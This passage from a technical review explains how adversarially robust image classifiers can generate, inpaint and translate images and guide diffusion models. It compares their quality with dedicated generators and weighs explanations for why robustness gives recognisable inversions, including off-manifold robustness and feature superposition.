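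The rule is a heuristic that relies on coordinates being comparable in scale. If the stripes coordinate rarely exceeds 0.5 even for striped animals, continuing until it reaches 1.3 will exaggerate the stripes. One could instead stop at the level the coordinate reaches in photographs that have the feature.

The best-known examples add "stripes" and "red limbs" to randomly chosen photographs. Neither is a class in Restricted ImageNet, and people chose the names after looking at the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues also show results for randomly chosen coordinates, which makes it less likely that the named ones are rare successes. They did not measure how much of each photograph stayed the same.

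Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, protect the photograph in a different way, by confining the change to one region:

maximise over x′: R(x′)ᵢ − λ·‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

The mask m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the penalty counts only changes outside the region. They repeated this with different coordinates and masks to paint features such as grass and sky into a photograph one after another.

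### Generating an image of a chosen class

The same search can raise a class score instead of a coordinate. Tsipras and colleagues had already turned photographs into other classes this way. To generate an image without a photograph, Santurkar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the pixels over all training photographs of the class.
2. Draw a random image from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
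3. Run PGD from this image to lower the loss for the class. For ImageNet they take 60 steps of size 1 and stay within an L2 distance of 40 from the start.

PGD produces only one result from each starting image, so the variety comes from step 2. A full covariance for a 224-by-224 colour image would have more than 22 billion entries, so they first shrink the photographs to a quarter of their width and height, then enlarge the random image.

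The random image has the typical colours and neighbouring-pixel correlations of the class, so some of the colour and layout in the result comes from the photographs' statistics, which act as a weak image prior.

Santurkar and colleagues used the Inception Score to compare their images with those from two GANs. The score is high if the Inception classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set.

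| Dataset | Real images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN, the leading GAN at the time, although it labelled only 45% of images correctly. But its FID, for which lower is better, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to work on other networks too, so Inception labels them with great confidence. GANs, by contrast, train against a discriminator, which favours a low FID. The image sizes also differed (224 pixels for the classifier, 256 for BigGAN), and BigGAN's Inception Score falls to 166.5 at 128 pixels. The FID is the better guide here, and by that measure the classifier was well behind BigGAN.

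### Repairing and translating photographs

Santurkar and colleagues used the same step for several other tasks by changing the start and the constraint.

**Inpainting** fills in a missing part of a photograph. The search raises the score of the photograph's class and penalises changes outside the missing patch. The search needs the class label, which the classifier can usually predict from the damaged photograph. Some failures looked plausible but differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong.

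**Translation** turns, say, a horse into a zebra by training a robust classifier on only those two classes, then changing a horse photograph to raise its zebra score. This doesn't require matched pairs of horses and zebras, but the classifier must have learned the animals themselves. One classifier, trained against L∞ changes, seems to have associated horses with blue sky, and its zebra-to-horse translations failed. Such failures are more useful than successful translations for finding out what a classifier has learned.

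**Super-resolution** enlarges a small photograph. The search starts from a blocky enlargement and raises the class score while staying close to that starting image. On Restricted ImageNet photographs enlarged eightfold, PSNR was 21.53, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard smooth enlargement, which is only about 5% less squared error. The results looked much sharper where the photograph showed something typical of its class, but sharp detail that fits the class may not match the original.

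A classifier may need very little robustness for such work. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) move and reshape objects in a photograph with a classifier trained at an ε of only 0.05. They chose it because it is as accurate as a standard network, and because more robust networks missed fine edges and details. This agrees with the decline in SSIM and LPIPS that Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found at high ε. However, MAGIC also uses a smoothness penalty, a discriminator for small patches and a network that controls the object's outline, so its pictures are weak evidence of what the classifier can do on its own.

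### Guiding a diffusion model

A robust classifier can also assist a generator that already makes realistic images. In classifier guidance, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the requested class at every denoising step of a diffusion model:

s · ∇ log p(y | xₜ, t)

Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t, y is the class, and s sets the strength of the push. A larger s makes images more typical of the class but less varied.

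Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, object that ordinary training rewards correct predictions and places almost no constraint on these gradients. They replaced the standard classifier with a robust one. An existing robust classifier would not do, because the classifier has to handle every level of noise, so they trained a new one:

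1. Add a random amount of noise to a training photograph.
2. Attack the noisy image with PGD, with ε = 0.5 and at most seven steps. Stop as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong, because a full attack on a very noisy image would overwhelm the classifier early in training.
3. Train the classifier to give the attacked image its correct label.

They tested three versions of the same diffusion model on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

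| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Standard classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Nearly all of the improvement in FID comes from using any guidance. Stronger guidance also raises precision and lowers recall, and the robust classifier ran at s = 1 while the standard one ran at s = 0.5. The comparison is still reasonable because each classifier ran at its best setting. FID may even overstate how well the standard classifier does, because that classifier's gradients could be acting as an attack on the Inception network that computes the score.

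People preferred the robust classifier's images by a modest margin. Kawar and colleagues used the robust and standard classifiers to generate 200 pairs of images, each pair from the same random noise, and asked people which image was more realistic and closer to its label. People chose the robust classifier's image in 40.4% of 5,018 answers and the standard classifier's in 32.4%. In the rest, they saw no difference.

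Robust gradients are still used to correct generators. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) run a flow-matching generator backwards from real photographs and record the intermediate images. They train a classifier to tell these from the intermediate images of ordinary generation, using adversarial training to keep its gradient stable and meaningful. The gradient then moves a new image towards the intermediate images that lead to real photographs. This correction lowered FID on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

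### Classifiers as energy functions

A class score tells a search what makes an image look more like a dog than a crab. It doesn't tell the search what makes an image look real. Grathwohl and colleagues, in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), found a place for this information in the logits of an ordinary classifier. Write f(x)[y] for the logit of class y. They define the probability of an image together with its label as

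p(x, y) = exp( f(x)[y] ) / Z

where Z is the total over all images and labels. Adding up the labels gives the probability of the image itself, p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with the energy

E(x) = −log Σ exp( f(x)[y] )

Images with lower energy are more likely. Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for every image, so we can search for likely images by lowering the energy without knowing Z.

Suppose one image has the logits 5, 1 and 0, and another has 2, −2 and −3. Softmax gives both images the same class probabilities, because each logit of the first image is 3 higher than the matching logit of the second. Their energies are −5.02 and −2.02, so under this definition the first image is e³, or about 20, times as likely. Ordinary training never uses this constant difference, so it can encode how realistic the image is.

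Grathwohl and colleagues train a classifier by combining the usual cross-entropy loss with a term that lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of images the model generates. They generate those images with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step down the energy gradient and adds a little random noise. Their classifier reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its generated images had an FID of 38.4.

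This training is unstable. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, repeated it and got 92.88% accuracy and an FID of 44.46, but all four runs collapsed after 115 to 132 passes through the data. Two of those runs used a modified sampler. In the two runs where the collapse was recorded, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within a single pass. A generated image with an abnormal energy probably triggered the collapse by producing a gradient thousands of times larger than usual, though this can't be confirmed from Knopov's logs.

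Adversarial training offers a way round the problem, since it tends to flatten the energy around real images, according to *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021). Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, build their method on it:

1. Train a robust classifier in the usual way, or take an existing one.
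2. Take images from an unrelated collection and lower their energy with PGD, without adding noise. The results are the network's current idea of realistic images.
3. Treat the energy as the output of a second classifier that separates real photographs from the images made in step 2, and train the network on this task and on robust classification together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. To generate images after training, run PGD as in step 2.

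In step 3, an image the network already classifies confidently and correctly contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so energies don't grow without limit. Robust classification also keeps the energy gradient small. When Yin and colleagues used standard classification instead, that gradient exploded.

The drawback is that the network learns which images are realistic but not how common they are, because at the ideal solution every real image has the same energy. The mix of generated images must therefore depend heavily on the starting images. On CIFAR-10, using noise instead of the unrelated collection raised the FID from 7.57 to 13.72.

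The next table compares the method to adversarial training alone and to the original energy-based training. The attacks use the L2 norm, with ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 3 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial only | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
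| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.57 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial only | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.46 |
| ImageNet | Yin and colleagues | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.29 |

(The adversarial-only ImageNet network trained against L∞ changes, which puts it at a disadvantage under this attack.)

The ImageNet rows show a limit of the earlier results of Santurkar and colleagues. Adversarial training alone is enough to produce recognisable features, but a set of images made with it still differs greatly from a set of photographs. Lowering the FID from 44.46 to 3.29 required training on generated images, which is close to what a GAN does. The resulting network is still a robust classifier, but its ability to generate images is no longer a by-product of robustness.

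### Against dedicated generators

An FID of 3.29 is as good as or better than those of several well-known generators on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, but the best generators of 2026 have far lower (better) FIDs. Most of these generate an autoencoder's compressed codes rather than pixels. The classifier works on pixels, so it is fairer to compare it with the generators in *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026) and *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026). For generators that produce compressed codes, *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) reports results for its own fast generator and for slower ones.

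| Generator | Works on | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | Pixels | 1 | 6.95 |
| ADM-G, diffusion | Pixels | 250 | 4.59 |
| LDM-4-G, diffusion | Codes | 250 | 3.60 |
| VAR-d16, autoregressive | Codes | 10 | 3.30 |
| Robust classifier of Yin and colleagues | Pixels | 36 | 3.29 |
| *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* | Pixels | Many | 1.55 |
| *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* | Pixels | Many | 1.52 |
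| Xu and Wang | Codes | 3 | 1.11 |
| GenFirst | Codes | Many | 0.97 |

The classifier is also small, with 198 million parameters, compared with 725 million for the model that scores 1.55. Someone who only wants images has little reason to choose it. Its advantage is that the same network classifies and generates images. For example, running PGD on a photograph of an iguana towards "bullfrog" shows how the image would have to change for this classifier to label it a bullfrog, and none of the changes come from a second network.

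### Recognisable images without adversarial training

All the classifiers that produced good images above had adversarial training. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get recognisable images from standard CLIP models, which had none. They start with a written description, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and search for an image whose CLIP embedding points in the same direction as that of the text. A plain search over pixels gives noise, as it did when Croce and colleagues tried to invert standard CLIP. Fort and Whitaker instead write the image as a sum of many images of different sizes:

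x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ resize(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is an r-by-r image, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The formula scales them all to full size, adds them up, and applies tanh to keep the result within the allowed brightness range. The search adjusts all the Pᵣ at once.

The sum can still represent any image, because the largest component could produce any image by itself, but it changes how fast the search moves in different directions. For example, if an image has two pixels and we leave out the tanh, we can write the pixels as c + d₁ and c + d₂, where c is the one-pixel component. If the gradient is 1 for both pixels, a plain search with step size η lowers each by η. In the new form, c affects both pixels, so its gradient is 2. Each pixel falls by 2η through c and by η through its own component, or 3η in total. If the gradients are instead 1 and −1, they cancel in c, and the pixels change by η in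 opposite directions, as in the plain search. The two neighbouring pixels therefore brighten or darken together three times as fast as they change in opposite directions.

In a full-sized image the effect is far larger, because the one-pixel component adds up the gradients of 50,176 positions. Broad areas of colour and large shapes form much faster than fine patterns, and the search stops after 100 steps.

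Two further measures work against fine patterns. At every step, the search averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and with random noise added. This does little to strengthen patterns that work only in one exact position or only without noise. The search also averages over three CLIP models, though Fort and Whitaker found that one is enough. In their comparison, the copies and the three models gave the images some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the components of different sizes produced a natural-looking picture.

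This way of writing the image is an image prior, which Fort and Whitaker call a "multi-resolution prior". It favours images in which most of the contrast lies in large shapes, as in photographs, and this preference comes from the search rather than from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker point out that the strength of coarse and fine detail in a generated image follows the same law as in natural photographs, but the prior may be responsible for much of that. Running the same search on a CLIP model with random weights would show how much.

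The content, however, must come from CLIP, because summing resized images doesn't make a volcano more likely to appear. The same method recovered the main elements, colours and layout of photographs from their CLIP embeddings, which have only 512 numbers. It can also edit a photograph, for example by covering a road with snow. Evidently, a standard network can guide a search to recognisable content if something else keeps the search away from fine patterns, while a robust network can do so without that help.

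Direct Ascent Synthesis also relies on its prompts. Most of the examples add weighted phrases to the description, some to improve the style and others, such as "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative weight, to stop the search from writing words from the description into the picture. Fort and Whitaker show example images but report no FID, and they note that quality varies between runs and prompts. They suggest that all discriminative models contain the beginnings of an ability to generate, which goes well beyond their tests. Their generated images come from CLIP, which learned from captions that often describe a whole scene and its style. Even some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason.

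## Why robust networks give recognisable inversions

A plain search finds recognisable images when run on robust networks, but standard networks need extra techniques such as Direct Ascent Synthesis. Adversarial training must therefore change which directions the search follows. Researchers explain this change in several ways, which are easier to compare using a network small enough to solve by hand.

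### A linear example

Suppose an image has only two features, where x₁ is the strength of something visible, such as a dog's outline, and x₂ is the strength of a faint pattern. The original image is (1, 0), which has the outline and no pattern. The search starts from (0, 0).

If the network computes R = x₁ + 10·x₂, the target is 1. The gradient is (1, 10), so every step changes the pattern ten times as much as the outline, and the search stops at about (0.01, 0.10). The result matches the target, but the outline has only 1% of its original strength, and the image still looks like the start. If the network computes R = x₁ instead, the target is still 1, but the search can reach it only at (1, 0).

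*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the general rule for a linear output w·x. The smallest change to x that shifts the output by g is g·w/‖w‖², which has length g/‖w‖. For g = 1, the length is about 0.1 with weights (1, 10) and 1 with weights (1, 0).

Both networks reduce the image to one number, so the second network's better picture doesn't come from storing more information. The original image is a perfect match for both networks, but they differ in which match lies closest to the start of the search. The second network ignores the pattern completely, so a search from (0, 0.05) would end at (1, 0.05), and nobody would notice the leftover pattern.

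Now let the network classify images by the sign of R, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. An adversary with an L2 limit of ε does the most damage by moving the image directly against the weights:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·w·(x + δ) = y·w·x − ε·‖w‖

The adversary always takes ε·‖w‖ off the score for the correct label, so the robust objective penalises large weights. Suppose the training images are (1, 0.1) for one class and (−1, −0.1) for the other, so that the faint pattern also predicts the label. With ε = 0.25, the scores and cross-entropy losses are:

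| Weights | Ordinary score | Ordinary loss | Score under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 2 | 0.13 | −0.51 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Standard training favours the first network, and robust training favours the second. If the second network's weights were doubled to (2, 0), its ordinary score would be 2 and its score under attack would be 1.5. Standard training would then favour neither network, but robust training would still favour the second.

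With an L2 adversary, the pattern keeps a weight in proportion to its strength, because the weights with the smallest L2 norm that give an ordinary score of 2 are proportional to (1, 0.1). With the weights (1, 0.1), the search ends at about (0.99, 0.10), where the outline is plainly visible. An L∞ adversary instead lowers the score by ε·(|w₁| + |w₂|). The weights that keep this reduction smallest, for the same ordinary score, are (2, 0), which ignore the pattern.

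*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves that for linear classifiers, each way of limiting the adversary produces its own penalty on the weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro and Bach, 2023) shows that adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso, two classical methods of shrinking weights.

Random noise is much less effective as a penalty. In an image of 150,528 numbers, a random change has on average 1/150,528 of its squared length along any one direction, whereas an adversary can put the whole change along the direction to which the network is most sensitive. This probably explains why the control networks that Feather and colleagues trained on random changes did not show the benefit of adversarial training.

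Deep networks are approximately linear only near a given image, where the gradient takes the place of w. The penalty on the weights themselves applies less well to deep networks. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained networks with different values of ε and found that the weights shrank only when ε was above 1.

### Robustness as a prior on features

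The example assumes that the visible feature is the strong one. Engstrom and colleagues suggest why robust networks should learn features that people can see. Small changes to an image don't usually change what people see in it. Training a network to ignore the same changes should push it towards the features people use. They compare adversarial training to convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the image.

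On this view, adversarial training acts as a prior on the network, which would explain why the search needs no separate prior on the picture. This view also suggests a way to improve the features. Researchers choose the set of changes allowed during training, and a set closer to all the changes people ignore should give better inversions.

However, this argument is incomplete, because training covers only changes of size 3, while a search from one photograph to another may change the image by 100 or more. Engstrom and colleagues observe that the benefits extend far beyond the training radius, but insensitivity to small changes doesn't imply anything about images that far away. A network can also share this insensitivity with people and still have others that people lack, as Jacobsen found.

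Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many images a network accepts that people would not:

1. They started from random noise and raised the probability of one class until it passed 90%.
2. They repeated this to collect many such images for each class.
3. They estimated the number of independent directions in which the images vary.

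The images that a standard WideResNet accepts as one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, photographs of one class vary in about 10. If a network accepts images that vary in almost every direction, an accepted image lies close to any starting point, so a search barely has to change the image it starts from.

Across 18 networks, those that accepted images in fewer directions were more accurate under attack, and a search had to move further to reach an image they accepted. But even the most robust networks accepted images in far more directions than photographs vary in. The accepted images began to resemble their class only for the few classes with the lowest number of directions. Robust networks may therefore be insensitive to some of the same changes as people and still be very far from human perception.

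The number of directions partly depends on what it is supposed to explain. If a tiny change is enough to pass 90%, the collected images are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A high number of directions and a short distance may then both result from the same sensitivity, rather than the first causing the second.

### Ignoring directions that lead away from real images

Photographs make up a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, in the space of all pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph lead along the sheet to another plausible photograph, for example one in which the dog's head has turned slightly. Most lead off the sheet, to a photograph with a film of noise over it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that robust networks have meaningful gradients because they largely ignore changes that lead off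 the sheet. They define this off-manifold robustness as

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ

Here f is the network's output for one class, u is random noise, and u_off is the part of the noise that points off the sheet. A small ρ means the network responds mostly to the part of the noise that stays on the sheet.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the sheet. This is because small noise changes f by the dot product of the gradient and the noise. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so each direction contributes in proportion to the square of the gradient's component in that direction. In the linear example, suppose every real image has x₂ = 0, so the sheet is the x₁ axis. The ratio is then 100/101, or about 0.99, for R = x₁ + 10·x₂ and zero for R = x₁.

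This theorem makes the puzzle measurable but doesn't solve it, because adversarial training penalises sensitivity equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the classification loss. A network has to respond to some changes along the sheet to tell dogs from crabs, so reducing its sensitivity there lowers its accuracy. It can become less sensitive to changes off the sheet without losing accuracy. If x₂ is zero in every training image, its weight has no effect on the ordinary loss, so standard training leaves the weight at its random starting value. Any penalty on sensitivity removes the weight without raising the ordinary loss.

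To test this on real networks, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training, a penalty on the size of the gradient, and random noise. Random noise can work because it can be much larger in total than an adversary's change. They estimated the sheet with an autoencoder, which gave 128 directions along it at each photograph, out of 3,072. Then they added noise along the sheet or off it and measured how much the output changed.

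They also measured how meaningful the gradients were. A diffusion model can estimate the score, which is the direction in which an image becomes more typical of real images. The researchers compared each gradient with the score using LPIPS. As they made the training more robust, the networks passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Response off the sheet | Response along the sheet | Accuracy | Likeness of gradients to the score |
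|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, falling slowly | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along the sheet | Roughly constant | Still good | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

The pattern was similar across training methods, so it doesn't depend on having an adversary. On small ImageNet images, too much adversarial training reduced both accuracy and similarity to the score. This fits Rojas-Gomez and colleagues' finding that SSIM and LPIPS were best at an intermediate ε.

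The middle regime is named after the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier, which uses the exact likelihood of every image in every class. If the background is unrelated to the label, changing it makes the image more or less likely by the same factor in every class. These effects cancel, so the classifier's gradient covers only the object. Srinivas and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

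In a dataset with many classes, the background usually helps predict the label, so the best classifier would use water as evidence for the label "boat". A robust network that does the same is not failing at predicting labels, even if people would call the water irrelevant.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found related evidence in the representations of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. They kept only the directions in which the representations of real images vary most and passed the result to the last layer. As they kept more directions, accuracy under attack first rose and then fell, peaking at just nine directions with plain adversarial training. Attacks therefore seem to work largely through directions in which the representations of real images differ little.

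Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that the score only approximates the gradient of the best classifier. Their autoencoder may also reproduce smooth shapes better than fine texture, so some real texture may count as off the sheet. The theorem covers only small changes to a photograph, whereas an inversion often starts from noise, far from the sheet. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still cites their explanation as a reason for using robust networks to find paths between images.

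### Training for meaningful gradients

If robustness and meaningful gradients are two sides of one property, training for meaningful gradients should make a network robust. Ganz and colleagues tested this without showing the network any altered images. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ · Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cos( ∇f_c(x), g(x, c) ) ]

Here ∇f_c(x) is the gradient of the logit for class c, and g(x, c) is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The new term is zero when the two point the same way. In the linear example, with (1, 0) as the desired direction, the term is 0.90 for the weights (1, 10) and zero for the weights (1, 0), so it favours the same network as adversarial training.

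Nobody knows the ideal directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest is the direction from the current image towards a single training image chosen for each class. The most principled takes a diffusion model's score for the class and subtracts its score for images in general, leaving the direction that makes the image more typical of that class in particular. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to an L2 distance of 0.5; ViT is a transformer.

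| Training | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, attacked | ViT, ordinary | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| Towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 78.1% | 15.5% |
| Directions from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

On ResNet-18, training the gradients gave almost as much robustness as adversarial training but lowered ordinary accuracy more. On ViT, it beat adversarial training on both robustness and ordinary accuracy. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, its accuracy under attack was 66.0%, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training. Raising λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the networks more robust.

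Gradients and robustness are thus linked in both directions, which makes it harder to treat meaningful gradients as a mere by-product of adversarial training. But gradients may not need to be meaningful to improve robustness. An arbitrary photograph of a truck shows little about how a particular dog should change to look like a truck, yet training gradients to point towards such photographs raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from zero to 46.6%. Two photographs differ mostly in broad patches of light and colour, so most of the benefit could come from the gradients being smooth. Ganz and colleagues could have tested this by training gradients to point towards smooth images with no recognisable content.

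They also judged by eye whether gradients were meaningful, using large targeted changes to photographs. They did not invert any representations. If the link holds, their networks should give more recognisable inversions than standard ones, but this remains a prediction.

### Less information, better pictures

Good inversions seem to show that robust networks keep a lot of information about the image. Terzi and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the popular information bottleneck theory, in which a classifier generalises well by keeping only what it needs for the label. They also show that adversarial training lowers the Fisher information a representation carries about the image, which raises the question of how the representation can also become easier to invert.

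Fisher information measures how much an output changes in response to a small change in the input, relative to the randomness in the output. For a linear classifier with two classes, Terzi and colleagues calculate its total as

c·‖w‖², where c is the average of p·(1 − p)

and p is the predicted probability of one class. In the linear example, the total is about 10.6 for the weights (1, 10) and 0.2 for (1, 0). Adversarial training would thus remove about 98% of the Fisher information while turning an unrecognisable inversion into a recognisable one. There is no contradiction, because 100 of the 101 parts of the first network's sensitivity concern the faint pattern.

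Even a uniform loss of sensitivity does not necessarily make the inversion worse. If a network computes 0.1·x₁ instead of x₁, its squared sensitivity is 100 times lower, but multiplying the result by ten recovers x₁ exactly. A trained network adds no random noise, so a weak response can still preserve every detail.

The weak response matters when there is noise. If the output has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, one can still estimate x₁ to within about 0.1 from the first network, but only to within about 1 from the second, which is useless if x₁ runs from 0 to 1. Training adds such noise because each update uses a small random batch of images, which makes the change in the weights partly random. Terzi and colleagues define effective information as the information that survives this noise. They argue that a robust network reduces the information its classifier can effectively use,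 while other details remain in the representation, where a search can find them.

To show what the classifier uses, researchers added noise to its weights, computed a photograph's representation with the noisy weights, and inverted it with the original ones. The resulting "effective images" lost detail that ordinary inversions kept, but not all the features that remained were sensible. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the colour green was strongly associated with frogs.

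If robust representations keep details that the original labels don't require, those details should be useful for other tasks. Terzi and colleagues took ResNet-50s trained on one dataset, kept nearly all of the network fixed, and trained a new linear classifier on another dataset:

| Trained on | New task | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 64.2% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 36.6% | 58.3% |
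| ImageNet | House numbers | 50.5% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 53.6% | 35.9% |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 88.4% | 66.3% |

The robust networks did better on tasks unlike the original one and worse on tasks close to it. Distinguishing dog breeds probably requires fine details, and a robust network responds to these too weakly. The result on house numbers supports the argument of Terzi and colleagues more directly, since neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet has labels for digits. When the researchers retrained the whole network instead of only the last part, most of the robust networks' advantage disappeared, so the networks differ in what is easy to read from their representations.

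Another of their experiments suggests that some inversions are poor because the search fails. They added noise to the weights before the search began and kept it fixed throughout. On a robust network, the search then needed about 200 steps instead of 8,000 and produced clearer pictures. The target still came from the network without noise, so checking whether the pictures match it closely requires re-encoding them with the original weights.

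### Features that share neurons

In the linear example, two features have to share one output. The same happens on a large scale in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became easier to attack as they represented more features, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may even be the main cause.

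Each feature has a direction in the space of activations. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly raises the readings of others:

reading of feature j = a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i·(v_i·v_j)

Here a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction. Real images contain few features at a time, so the sum is normally small, but an adversary can make it large. If 400 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.025 raises the dog reading by 400·0.025·0.1 = 1, although no single change is noticeable. The total change has an L2 size of 0.5, half the size of the change needed to raise the dog feature itself by 1.

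If this account is right, a search on a standard network can match a dog's representation by faintly activating hundreds of unrelated features, and the resulting picture will look like noise or like the image the search started from. If features overlap less, the search has to add a dog to the picture. Raising one coordinate of the representation should also produce a single recognisable pattern more often, because a neuron that isn't shared among many features can represent just one.

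Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and robustness on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Features overlapped about twice as much in standard networks as in robust ones.

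Nobody knows the true features of real networks, but sparse autoencoders give an indirect measure of how much those features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations from a few directions in a large learned list, which should be harder if many features overlap. Among ResNet-18s trained with ε from 0 to 5, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors. PGD attacks also raised the number of active directions in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many features at once.

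Huang and colleagues repeated the autoencoder test on transformers trained on ImageNet. Adding synthetic images to adversarial training made the networks more robust and lowered the reconstruction error, as did aligning their representations with those of a diffusion model. All of these networks had adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't compare robust networks with standard ones. The reconstruction error may also depend on more than how much features overlap. On CIFAR-10, synthetic images also led to representations that used fewer dimensions, which may make them easier to reconstruct whatever the overlap. Fewer dimensions can't fully explain the lower error, though, since aligning with the diffusion model increased the number of dimensions.

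*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with the older idea of non-robust features. In a toy network like the one above, Elimadi made 30 features 30 times as strong as the other 70. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity, including two at which standard training kept all 100. A network that stores fewer features has less need to overlap them.

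The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the adversary could overwhelm any of the weak features. Its limit was 10% of the typical size of an input, which is about 1 at one of these levels, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2. The network also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means only "weak", not "useful for classification but fragile".

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that overlap alone can make a network vulnerable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, they trained small linear networks to pick the class with the most evidence, and calculated the best attack from the overlaps. PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all classes at right angles to each other, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial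 example.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the logits. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted well which other logits an attack would change (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap in that layer can't be the only cause, although earlier layers may also have had overlaps. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

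They also connect superposition to the off-manifold account. An attack that exploits overlap between features activates them in combinations that don't occur in real images, so it usually moves the image off the manifold. The two accounts may then describe the same weakness, one in terms of the image and the other in terms of the activations.

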